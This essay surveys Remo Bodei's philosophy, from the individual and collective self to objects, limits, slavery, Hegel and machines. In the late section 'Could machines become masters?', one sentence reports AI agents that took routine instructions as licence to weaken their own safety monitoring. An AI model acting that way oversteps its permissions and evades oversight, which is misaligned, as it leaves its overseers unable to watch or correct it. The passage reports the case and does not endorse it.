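Bodei calls the individual self "I" and the group "We". Each needs the other, and neither can absorb it. He concedes that this is obvious, but the details are less so. In 1925 the sociologist Maurice Halbwachs argued that even private memories depend on social supports such as language, festivals, monuments and school books. For example, a woman who remembers a childhood afternoon alone in the garden still places it in the summer before she started school. Descartes tried to reach a self that needed nobody else, but to write "I think" he needed French and Latin, which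 he had learned from other people.

The sociologist Norbert Elias described a balance between We and I that changes over time. In Bodei's version, the balance in the West moved towards the I between Montaigne and Kant, and back towards the We in the first half of the twentieth century. Giovanni Gentile, the philosopher of Italian Fascism, taught that there is a We at the bottom of every I, and concluded that the state could speak for the individual. Bodei agrees that there is a We in every I but rejects Gentile's conclusion, because a self that others have helped to form can still disagree with them.

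*Il noi diviso* ("The divided We", 1998) applies this to republican Italy. In l'Unità's *Italiani d'Europa* (1998), Bodei said he had adapted the title from R. D. Laing's *The Divided Self*. Italians had lived by separate group moralities, he said, including those of Catholics, peasants, the carabinieri and the mafia, because these filled a void left by the state. The decisive date in the book is 8 September 1943, when Italy announced its armistice with the Allies and its institutions collapsed. *La scelta solitaria* (Bodei, 1998), an extract from the book, describes it as the hour when people were most alone with themselves. The mass parties then took over the moral role of the Fascist state. *Ethos e sentimenti del dopoguerra* (Bodei, 1998) calls them "ethical parties", lesser gods than the "ethical Church". They brought Italians into democracy, but also divided them into rigid camps that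 looked to Russia, the United States or the Vatican. Bodei hoped the camps could strengthen each other like the fibres of a rope, and thought this required a state that worked well enough to earn respect.

Bodei wanted people everywhere to use their freedom without being endlessly preoccupied with themselves, and to take responsibility for the rights of others without losing their individuality in a group. As an exercise, he suggested thinking seriously about the six billion people then alive, all of whom wanted recognition. He admitted that for most of them an identity free of the group's weight was a luxury out of reach.

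### Nielsen's objections

Nielsen ends his essay with several criticisms, one of which is that "I and We" may be too general. Simmel, Sartre and Anthony Giddens all said something similar, and Bodei's "We" covers the state, language, the body and the unconscious. Nielsen wants to know which We does what to whom, though he allows that the looseness also helps Bodei connect subjects that specialists keep apart. *Il noi diviso* partly answers him, because the groups in it have names and dates. But it also shows why the question matters. The ethical parties shaped people's inner lives much as the Fascist state had tried to, but the result was a democracy, and the term "colonisation" does not distinguish the two cases.

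Nielsen's more serious objection is that Bodei slides from "is" to "ought". Bodei calls an I without a We narcissistic and a We without an I totalitarian, and it is unclear whether he is describing them or condemning them. He denies that there are natural rights and traces modern rights to the French Revolution and other bloody struggles. Yet he concludes that it is "necessary" to restore every person's rights and dignity, whatever the circumstances. Nielsen objects that nothing in the argument makes this necessary. Bodei could reply that people can bind themselves by something they have made, as they do with a constitution. That works for people who already want to be bound, but Nielsen doubts that the narcissists in the first half of the book would see any point in it. He cites Erich Fromm's *Escape from Freedom* (1941) for the view that people run from the labour of being someone. Bodei's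 own explanation of fascism strengthens this doubt, because if giving up one's freedom is a relief, an appeal to take on more responsibility is unlikely to persuade the people who most need to hear it.

Nielsen also suspects that Bodei relies more on the creativity of Nietzsche's overman than on reason to save human values, which would put him closer to the postmodern critics of reason than he admits. This seems overstated. In the chapter the journal printed, Bodei says that the overman no longer interests us much except as history. He wants to keep alive the hope of an identity that is strong and free, coherent but open to change.

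### Things and objects

In *La vita delle cose* ("The life of things", 2009), Bodei wrote about supports for memory that are smaller than monuments and school books. He begins by distinguishing two words that Italians normally use as synonyms. *Oggetto*, "object", comes from the medieval Latin *objectum*, something thrown in the way, which he compares with the Greek *problema*, an obstacle. As Menzio (2014) explains in *Ritorno alle cose, amore per le cose*, an object resists us until we master it, and then we can do what we like with it. *Cosa*, "thing", comes from *causa*, a cause that people care about enough to defend. Bodei groups it with the Greek *pragma*, the German *Sache* and the Latin *res*, as in *res publica*, the affair that concerns everyone. A thing is therefore a knot of relations that a person feels involved in and does not want to control alone.

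The word histories illustrate the distinction well but do little to prove it, so it needs other support. Menzio mentions a psychoanalytic writer, Starace, who studies the same attachments but calls them attachments to "objects". Domus' *The life of things* (2009), a review by the philosopher Federico Vercellone, classes the English "thing" and the German *Ding* with objects, based on current usage. Yet both words once meant an assembly that met to settle a dispute, which would put them with *cosa*.

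Suppose a woman buys an aluminium coffee pot in 1960. In the shop it is a commodity, one of thousands with the same price, and in her kitchen it becomes a tool that nobody notices until the handle burns. When she dies, it becomes what Bodei calls an "orphan object", left behind by its owner. We may "adopt, reject or ignore" such an object, as he puts it (quoted in Sasso 2020, *La parola alle cose*). Her granddaughter adopts the pot. The burnt handle reminds her of Sunday mornings, and she would not exchange the pot for a new one. It has become a thing for her, but not for her cousin, who would sell it for five euros. Even for her family, it may not stay a thing for ever. Vercellone observes that family photographs, which once took the place of the household gods, can turn after a few generations into quirky, much-loved furnishings.

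Under Bodei's distinction, the same pot can be a commodity, an object or a thing, depending on who is dealing with it and when. If the cousin puts it on a market stall with a card about their grandmother, it is a thing and a commodity at once. Bodei thinks a thing is more than something a person is fond of, because it also holds traces of the work, tastes and prejudices of the world that made it. These traces are public, so a historian who never met the grandmother could learn from the pot how Italians made coffee at home and what their factories produced. But a new pot on the shop shelf has such traces too, so they cannot be what separates things from commodities.

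Menzio locates the difference in how long the attachment lasts. Buyers grow attached to consumer goods too, but only lightly, and the seller plans for the attachment to end so that they will buy again. This makes the difference one of degree, which is probably right. Vercellone asks whether commodities can also acquire meanings unrelated to the market, as pop art suggests. They can, as a child's attachment to a factory-made teddy bear shows. A better test might be whether the owner would accept an identical replacement. It works for the pot and the bear, but not for a rare watch, whose owner may refuse a substitute only because rarity keeps the price up.

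Bodei blames mass production for shortening the life of things, and he writes warmly about the older kind of home. Acocella (2021), in *La vita delle cose*, quotes him on the "laric atmosphere" of such homes, which helped objects become things. Bodei took the term from Rilke, and it derives from the *lares*, the Roman household gods. Wincław (2017), in *O życiu rzeczy*, finds this nostalgic and says Bodei's book offers no original solution, although he recommends it for its learning and style. The charge of nostalgia is fair, because families in such homes had fewer possessions to love and pawned them when the money ran out.

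Bodei turns for a remedy to art, which can take ordinary things out of use so that people look at them again. Dutch still-life painters showed fruit and glasses at their moment of perfection. Rembrandt did something similar with his own face in around eighty self-portraits, made over more than forty years. Bodei sees layers of the past in the late ones. They illustrate the puzzle at the start of *Destini personali*, since the man in them has plainly changed yet is still the same person. They also show that he knows he will die.

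### Which limits to keep

The philosopher Annalisa Caputo read these pages on Rembrandt back to Bodei in April 2017, at a public conversation about his book *Limite* ("Limit", 2016), and asked why people now treat old age as something to cure. He replies in *Osservazioni sul 'limite' e l'immagine di sé, oggi* (Bodei and Caputo, 2017) that people used to think real life began after death, so old age marked a passage to something better. Those who no longer believe this see old age only as an enemy. They fight it with exercise and surgery, and grab whatever life offers in case it does not come again.

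This is one case of a wider confusion. Bodei wrote *Limite* because he thought people no longer knew which limits to cross and which to keep. The Greeks and Romans, he says, believed that the gods had fixed the limits and punished anyone who went beyond them, as in the fall of Icarus. Christianity told people to be as perfect as God, a goal they could approach but never reach, while still forbidding them to pry into the secrets of God, nature and power. Modern Europeans pried into all three. Bernardino Telesio studied nature by its own principles, the Reformers reopened the questions of grace and destiny, and Machiavelli described how rulers use violence and deceit. This led to the triumphant belief that people could overcome every limit, which Bodei thinks the crises of the new century have disproved.

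He does not want the old prohibitions back. He defends "It is forbidden to forbid", the slogan students wrote on the walls of Paris in 1968, as a protest against authoritarianism. His only complaint is that people later took it to mean "let's do as we please". In *Destini personali* he had also urged readers to leave behind a culture of rigid borders and closed identities. The limits he wants to keep are mainly moral ones, together with an awareness of death. He says it would do people good to remember death now and then, though he does not think they should dwell on it all the time.

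Bodei's argument about death comes from Freud's short essay on transience. Freud describes a walk with two companions, whom Bodei identifies as Rilke and Lou Andreas-Salomé. In Bodei's retelling, Rilke grieves that everything passes, and Salomé, who has read Spinoza, feels that we are eternal. Freud answers that life is precious because it is short, just as gold is precious because it is rare. This is a good reason not to despair of a short life, but a weaker reason to refuse a longer one. Time would still be scarce in a life of 120 years, and few people think that life became less precious when doctors learned to cure childhood diseases.

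Globalisation is a harder case, because it removes many limits at once. In a passage from *Limite* that the Fondazione di Sardegna reprinted, Bodei calls it one of the main causes of their fall. He thinks it began long ago, and quotes Edmund Burke's remark of 1777 that "the great map of mankind is unrolled at once". Since the end of the Cold War, markets, finance, travel, migration and schooling have all expanded, bringing distant civilisations into closer contact. Physical borders have become easy to cross, he adds, "for the more fortunate". A refugee may still wait years at a frontier that a banker can send money across in seconds. Bodei's qualification suggests that we should ask of any limit who can cross it and who is worse off when it falls, but he does not say in the passage which borders ought to stay.

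Bodei's general answer is that people need a new "capacity for judgement". He had said the same about the passions in 2011, when he told Taglioli to look at the parts of each situation rather than rely on general categories, so he seems to have left out a criterion on purpose. He also told Caputo that morality has no foundation of rock, and that its rules are precious because they are fragile. But fragility cannot be what makes a rule worth keeping, since many bad rules are fragile too.

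In judging a limit, Bodei considers whether it protects people or only the authority that imposed it, whether life would be worth less without it, and whether removing it would leave anyone's rights and dignity exposed. These considerations can conflict. A government that stops its citizens from moving their savings abroad during a banking crisis restricts their freedom, but it may also keep the banks open for people who have nowhere else to put their money. Two people who shared all of Bodei's concerns could still disagree about whether to lift the restriction, and he gives no rule for settling the disagreement.

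## Domination, from slaves to artificial intelligence

Bodei planned *Dominio e sottomissione* ("Domination and submission", 2019) in the 1970s as a book about a few famous pages of Hegel on lords and servants. He dropped the project and took it up again several times. According to *Metamorfosi di un rapporto di potere asimmetrico* (Arces, 2020), a review for a journal of Roman law, he shaped most of the material only in his last ten or fifteen years. Domination and submission form a very unequal relation of power, in which one party commands and the other depends on its will. Slavery is the most rigid case. By then Bodei had broadened the subject to ask how the West got from slavery to the idea that all people are equal, and what might happen to that idea once machines can think and decide. The Università di Torino (2020), announcing a discussion of the book, called it perhaps the theoretical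 summa of his work.

Bodei (2022) explains in *Dominio y sometimiento*, the Spanish translation, that a complete history of slavery would never end. He therefore chose a few exemplary situations, deliberately far apart, and joined them as a film editor does. He kept to the West and to philosophical theories that had passed into common sense. The method works well for showing how an old doctrine reappears in new circumstances, but it is less good at showing causes, because it leaves out whatever kept the doctrine alive in between.

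### The slave who understands orders

Bodei traces Aristotle's doctrine of slavery, which depends on the word *logos*, Greek for speech and reason. For Aristotle, *logos* includes the capacity to grasp and set ends. He calls a slave an animate tool, and thinks a slave has enough *logos* to follow an order but not enough to decide what to aim at, so a master has to decide for him. In Aristotle's view, a slave told to dig a well can understand, fetch a spade and dig, but he could not have worked out for himself what a household needs or what a good life in it would be.

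In the same book of the *Politics*, Aristotle imagines shuttles that weave by themselves and plectra that play the lyre unaided, like the tripods of Hephaestus, which rolled into the gods' assembly on their own. With such tools, he says, masters would need no slaves. Bodei finds a possible source in a comedy by Crates of Athens, in which bread kneads itself, fish grills itself and the soap comes when called. Aristotle presented such tools as impossible, but his argument makes slavery depend on the state of technology, and Bodei uses this to link slaves and machines.

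Aristotle's doctrine has problems even on its own terms. Fussi (2020), in *La schiavitù e la sua giustificazione*, points out that understanding orders already takes more reason than a living body alone could have, and that some slaves were teachers, better educated than their owners. Aristotle also allows a master to be friends with a slave "as a human being", which undermines his case. Bodei notes that Aristotle admits nature often fails to match bodies and minds to social rank. If so, some slaves ought to be free and some masters ought to be slaves, which turns a defence of the existing order into a criticism of it.

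Fussi disagrees with Bodei about where Aristotle thought slavery came from. Bodei traces it to cowardice in war, since the loser preferred life to freedom and so showed that he deserved to serve. Roman lawyers derived *servus*, "slave", from *servare*, "to save", because the victor had spared the captive. Bodei reads the same idea into a proverb that Aristotle quotes, that people who cannot face danger bravely are the slaves of their attackers. Fussi replies that Aristotle is explaining there why a city must be strong in war to enjoy peace, and is not asking whether a captured soldier should have killed himself. The women and children whom the Greeks enslaved had not fought, and Bodei himself says that the ancients often went to war to get slaves.

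Fussi seems right about the text. The idea that the servant chose survival over freedom is best known from Hegel, and Bodei, who had started from Hegel, probably had Hegel's version in mind when he read Aristotle.

### The conquest of the Americas

From Greece, Bodei turns to sixteenth-century Spain, where scholars debated whether the Crown could justly make war on the peoples of the Americas and rule them. Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, a priest and humanist, argued that it could, because the Indians were slaves by nature in Aristotle's sense and war would save the victims of human sacrifice. Bartolomé de Las Casas, a Dominican who had been a bishop in Mexico, argued against him at Valladolid in 1550 and 1551. Las Casas had told the court of Charles V in 1519 that Aristotle was a pagan and was burning in hell. He asked Europeans to judge even cannibalism in the context of the civilisation that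 practised it, though he never doubted that Christianity was superior and would win in the end.

Bodei thinks the debate was more than a cover for plunder. Educated Spaniards relied on Aristotle, Christian doctrine and medieval scholastic natural law, none of which had prepared them for the societies they found. In his view, the debate produced the first theory of human rights. It also produced early versions of colonial doctrine and of "humanitarian" war, which he connects with the modern "responsibility to protect", the principle that other states may step in when a government fails to protect its own people.

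According to Arces, Bodei finds the theory of rights in Francisco de Vitoria, a theologian at Salamanca. This choice is awkward because, as Baccelli (2018) shows in *En el umbral de la modernidad*, Vitoria used his theory of natural rights to justify wars of conquest. He thought, for example, that Spaniards had a right to travel and trade in the Americas, and so had a cause for war against any people who kept them out by force. Sepúlveda also believed in a common humanity, and inferred from it that the Spaniards had a duty to subjugate the Indians. Baccelli finds the real break in Las Casas, who reversed the theory of just war and attributed rights to the Indians.

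Bodei's claim is therefore more convincing for Las Casas than for Vitoria. The word "first" is also open to dispute, since Rigotti notes that other scholars trace human rights to the wars of religion that followed the Reformation. The debate did very little for Africans. By the estimate Rigotti gives, slave traders shipped between 12 and 17 million of them to the Americas. Las Casas himself had at first recommended importing African slaves, but later regretted it.

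As in *Destini personali*, Bodei traces rights to past struggles, not to human nature. He says people are not born free and equal but become so. He calls dignity a "dam against the inhuman". Marzano (2020), in *La corazza protettiva della dignità*, asks what happens when the civilisation that built the dam collapses. The German constitution of 1919 declared citizens equal before the law, but it did not stop the Nazis. A belief in natural dignity might not have stopped them either, since many sixteenth-century Spaniards believed in natural law and still enslaved people. The German case shows that rights are fragile, which Bodei accepts, but not that grounding them in nature would make them safer.

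### Lords, servants and the end of history

Bodei began with the pages of the *Phenomenology of Spirit* that describe two people who each want the other to recognise them as free. Each fights to prove that he values freedom more than life. If one dies, the survivor has nobody to recognise him. The story can continue only if one gives in, from fear of death, and becomes the other's servant.

The lord now has recognition, but it means little to him because it comes from someone he does not regard as an equal. He also depends on the servant for everything he consumes. The servant has to postpone his own desires and give shape to things. He can see from a table he has made that he can change the world. He has feared death and learned discipline, and he comes closer than the lord to knowing himself as a free being. Bodei takes the scene as a theoretical account of how hierarchies begin in violence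 and how an independent self can still develop within them.

Alexandre Kojève, who lectured on Hegel in Paris in the 1930s, interpreted all human history through Hegel's scene of master and servant. In his reading, the servants' struggle leads through the French Revolution to a state in which everyone recognises everyone else and nothing is left to fight for. Kojève had reservations about this outcome, because he thought that people who only consumed and were content would sink back into something like animal life. In 1989 Francis Fukuyama used Kojève's idea to interpret the victory of liberal democracy in the Cold War.

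Bodei denies that Hegel's dialectic leads to an end of history, and Hegel's text supports him. The servant does not overthrow anybody. The next pages are about Stoics and sceptics, who look for freedom in thought while the world stays as it is, and then about an unhappy religious consciousness. The idea that the servant successfully revolts is mostly Kojève's addition, which he took from Marx.

Bodei also thinks that events have refuted the predictions of Kojève and Fukuyama. This is less clear, because Fukuyama never said that wars and dictatorships would stop, only that no rival ideal would replace liberal democracy. Bodei's worry about "decivilisation" is a better reply. He suggests that people who have lost confidence in the future may stop trying to be rational and autonomous and settle for satisfying more immediate needs. If enough citizens did so, liberal democracy could fail without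 a rival ideal replacing it.

### Reason without enemies

Bodei thinks the Greeks tied *logos* (reason) to *polemos* (war). They attributed reason to men who had mastered the animal fear of death, and excluded everyone who supposedly had not. Bodei asks whether there could be a "hospitable" reason that does not depend on excluding anyone.

Freud, the zoologist Konrad Lorenz and the writer Elias Canetti all give grounds for doubt, because they hold that people never fully leave the animal condition. Canetti observed that commands are older than language, since dogs obey them, and that every command ultimately rests on a threat of death. He compared commands to thorns that stay in the flesh of those who obey. The thorns may still hurt decades later, and a person becomes freer only by refusing new ones and pulling out the old ones.

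Bodei answers with a thought experiment, which Borsari (2020) reconstructs in *Natura e animalità*. Bodei asks whether anything would still force people to fight over scarce resources if machines met everyone's basic needs, so that nobody had to risk their life to live. He presents this scenario as a limit that societies could approach but never reach. He concludes only that people become less aggressive as they become more secure, provided they also find some meaning in their lives.

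That is plausible for wars over food or land. It is a less convincing answer to Freud, who thought that aggression was older than property and would survive its abolition. It also has trouble with Hegel's two fighters, who want recognition rather than bread. Equal recognition might satisfy them, but no machine can satisfy everyone who wants to rank above others.

Borsari objects that the book treats animality mainly as a danger, something civilised people might fall back into, so that reason must still guard against it as an enemy. He prefers Bodei's 1998 essay on Adorno, in which reason recognises that it belongs to nature and learns to be receptive to things without trying to control them. The criticism is fair about the book's emphasis, but Bodei also mocks what he calls the "conceit of the species" there and asks whether human beings still need absolute dominion over every other creature.

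### Did machines end slavery?

The Greek word for a machine, *mechane*, also meant cunning. The ancients thought of machines as tricks played on nature, and looked down on the people who built them. Galileo showed that nobody can cheat nature in this way. With a set of pulleys that has four strands of rope, a man can raise a 100-kilogram stone by one metre using a quarter of the force, but he has to haul in four metres of rope. Leaving friction aside, he does as much work as he would without the pulleys. He gains because he can lift the stone whole, and because he can use a horse or a water wheel to pull the rope, which costs less than keeping a gang of men. For Bodei, this rational mechanics was the theoretical beginning of the civilisation of machines.

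Bodei writes that the first Industrial Revolution "practically eliminated" slavery by making it economically useless. He had one good ancient precedent, the water mill, which relieved the slave women who had ground grain by hand. But for about the first seventy years, the cotton industry had the opposite effect. Mills in Lancashire needed raw cotton, the cotton gin made it cheap to clean, and planters in the American South bought more people to grow and pick it. The number of slaves in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost four million in 1860. Mechanical pickers did not replace most hand labour in the cotton fields until the mid-twentieth century, long after abolition.

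Bodei knew much of this. Sapienza's *Dominio e sottomissione*, an unsigned synopsis on the Roman university's website, reports that he describes how the new machines made plantation work even more exhausting. He also gives a chapter to Haiti, where slaves freed themselves by revolt and founded a state in 1804. Elsewhere, acts of parliament or a civil war ended slavery. Machines may have made it easier for rich countries to do without slaves in the long run, but people ended slavery by politics and force, often while it was still profitable.

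Slavery also did not end everywhere. Bodei cites the 2018 Global Slavery Index, which put the number of people in slavery at 40.3 million. He attributes this to debt and sexual exploitation, but the figure also included some 15 million people in forced marriages. The next global estimate, published by the International Labour Organization and its partners in 2022, was 49.6 million for 2021, including 22 million in forced marriages. Machines have not freed these people, who cannot leave their situations. Few of them are legally anyone's property, however, so the estimates do not measure slavery as Aristotle or the planters understood it.

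Factories also brought a new kind of dependence, which Bodei describes by drawing on Marx. A slave could sometimes work slowly and could count on being fed, whereas a wage worker was free but driven by his own needs. Aristotle's scheme returned in a new form, in which the owners of capital knew the ends of the work and the worker was their animate tool. The comparison between slavery and wage labor has limits. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland, was delighted with the hard, dirty work he found on the docks of New Bedford because the pay was his own.

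### Blind thoughts

All these machines replaced muscles. Bodei traces the step to machines that replace thinking back to Leibniz, who noticed that people often reason with symbols without attending to what the symbols stand for. He called this "blind thought". For example, to multiply 47 by 6 on paper, a child says that six sevens are 42, writes the 2 and carries the 4. Six fours are 24, and the 4 she carried makes 28, so the answer is 282. She only has to follow the rules for the marks on the paper and doesn't have to picture six groups of 47 things.

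If the rules are enough, a device that follows them will get the same answer without understanding anything. Leibniz built a calculating machine on this principle in the 1670s, hoping to free the mind for nobler tasks. Bodei describes the long-term result with a play on the Gospel of John, in which the Word became flesh. He says the word has now become a machine. In his view, reason has separated from consciousness and now operates in devices outside the body, and the will has begun to do the same in machines that make decisions.

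The philosopher Barbara Henry would start the story earlier. In a discussion of the book, *Dominio e sottomissione* (Baccelli, Henry and Tomasello, 2021), she turns to Leonardo's science of machines and argues that tools have linked the material and the immaterial throughout human history. A tally stick, for example, already keeps a count outside its maker's head, and Leibniz added a device that could also calculate with it.

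In 2019, Bodei thought that people still had the advantage in relating to one another, in the nuances of their ideas and emotions, and in creativity. Their strength seemed to lie in being ambiguous and imperfect, and above all they were conscious. Creativity now distinguishes people from machines less clearly, at least in mathematics. OpenAI (October 2026) reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991. Consciousness is a separate matter, since blind thought can reach a correct result without it.

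### Could machines become masters?

Aristotle said that a slave lacks the *bouletikon*, the part of the soul that deliberates. In a passage Baccelli (2020) quotes in *Libertà nel lavoro e lavoro asservito*, Bodei asks whether human beings will end up as the "arm" of an artificial *logos* that knows more than they do and an artificial *bouletikon* that decides faster. Like Aristotle's slave, they would then carry out decisions without being able to make them.

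This could happen in two ways. Bodei raises the possibility that a machine might go beyond the ends people had set and follow a logic of its own that they could no longer understand. There is now some evidence of machines going beyond those ends. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026). Alternatively, machines might never want anything, but people might get out of the habit of judging. Bodei feared that constant exposure to blind thoughts which others have already "formatted" would dull the mind and weaken the will, until judgement became a branch of marketing. That would be a new form of the colonisation of consciousness he had described in 2002.

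Bodei thought democracy was at risk because companies collect enormous amounts of data and process them by secret rules that only a few people control. If a company hides its rules, a law can force it to publish them. But publication will not help much when a system has learned its rules from data and nobody can interpret them. A government might then have to test what the system does or forbid some uses of it. Bodei asked how to stop knowledge, and the power it gives, from gathering at the top of society, and his question applies in both cases.

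His main remedy was lifelong education, so that people would not become "stupid prostheses of intelligent machines". According to the Sapienza synopsis, he doubted that even this would be enough. The doubt is reasonable, since even a well-educated citizen cannot inspect a rule that its owner keeps secret.

Even so, Bodei rejected the choice between catastrophism and the worship of technology as abstruse, Arces reports. He compared the new devices to the Greek *pharmakon*, a drug that can cure or poison. According to Fondazione Pirelli's *Slaves or masters?*, he ended the book with Seneca's remark that the unexpected often happens and the expected often does not. Refusing to choose makes sense as a view about forecasting, but it gives less help with deciding which machines to build, because people have to make that decision even when they are uncertain about the effects.

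### Work and free time

Bodei set a forecast that machines would replace 47 per cent of jobs beside another that put the figure at 5 per cent. The range is still wide in 2026. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, November 2026) describes a report that found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the earlier trend predicted, but named AI only as a possible cause.

Bodei was more interested in what work does for the person who does it. For Hegel and Goethe, people grow by struggling with obstacles, as the servant does when he gives shape to things. Bodei asks what people will become when they no longer have to go through that discipline. This worry applies less to some jobs than to others. He also quotes Simone Weil, who worked in factories in the 1930s and found that the assembly line moved too fast for a worker even to daydream. Nobody formed a self through such work, so a machine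 that took it over would not have taken much away from the worker.

The last part of the book is about the free time that machines might create. Bodei borrows a Stoic comparison of time to the uncoiling of a hawser, a thick ship's rope. Its strands overlap and twist, and a personality is stronger the more strands it can weave together from its past and its relations with others. He again recommends deliberate pauses, like a ship dropping anchor, to keep free time from becoming another race to collect experiences. Bodei concedes in the introduction that such techniques affect only people's private lives, and that abundant free time may reach only "the most fortunate" parts of the planet.

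Baccelli's objection starts from that concession. He fears that the smart factory will coexist with servile work done by couriers, warehouse staff and immigrant farm labourers, who have few rights and no way to bargain collectively. Hannah Arendt had written in the 1950s that only servants can relieve people of the burden of biological life. Baccelli thinks her vision could come true with machines and slaves together, whereas Aristotle had assumed that self-working tools would make slaves unnecessary. During the pandemic, he notes, millions of people had to keep doing "essential" jobs while others worked from home. In the 2021 discussion, Federico Tomasello compares the digital revolution with the industrial one and sees both opportunities and challenges in it. But who gets the free time depends on wages, contracts and unions, and a courier paid by the delivery cannot stop working whenever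 he likes.
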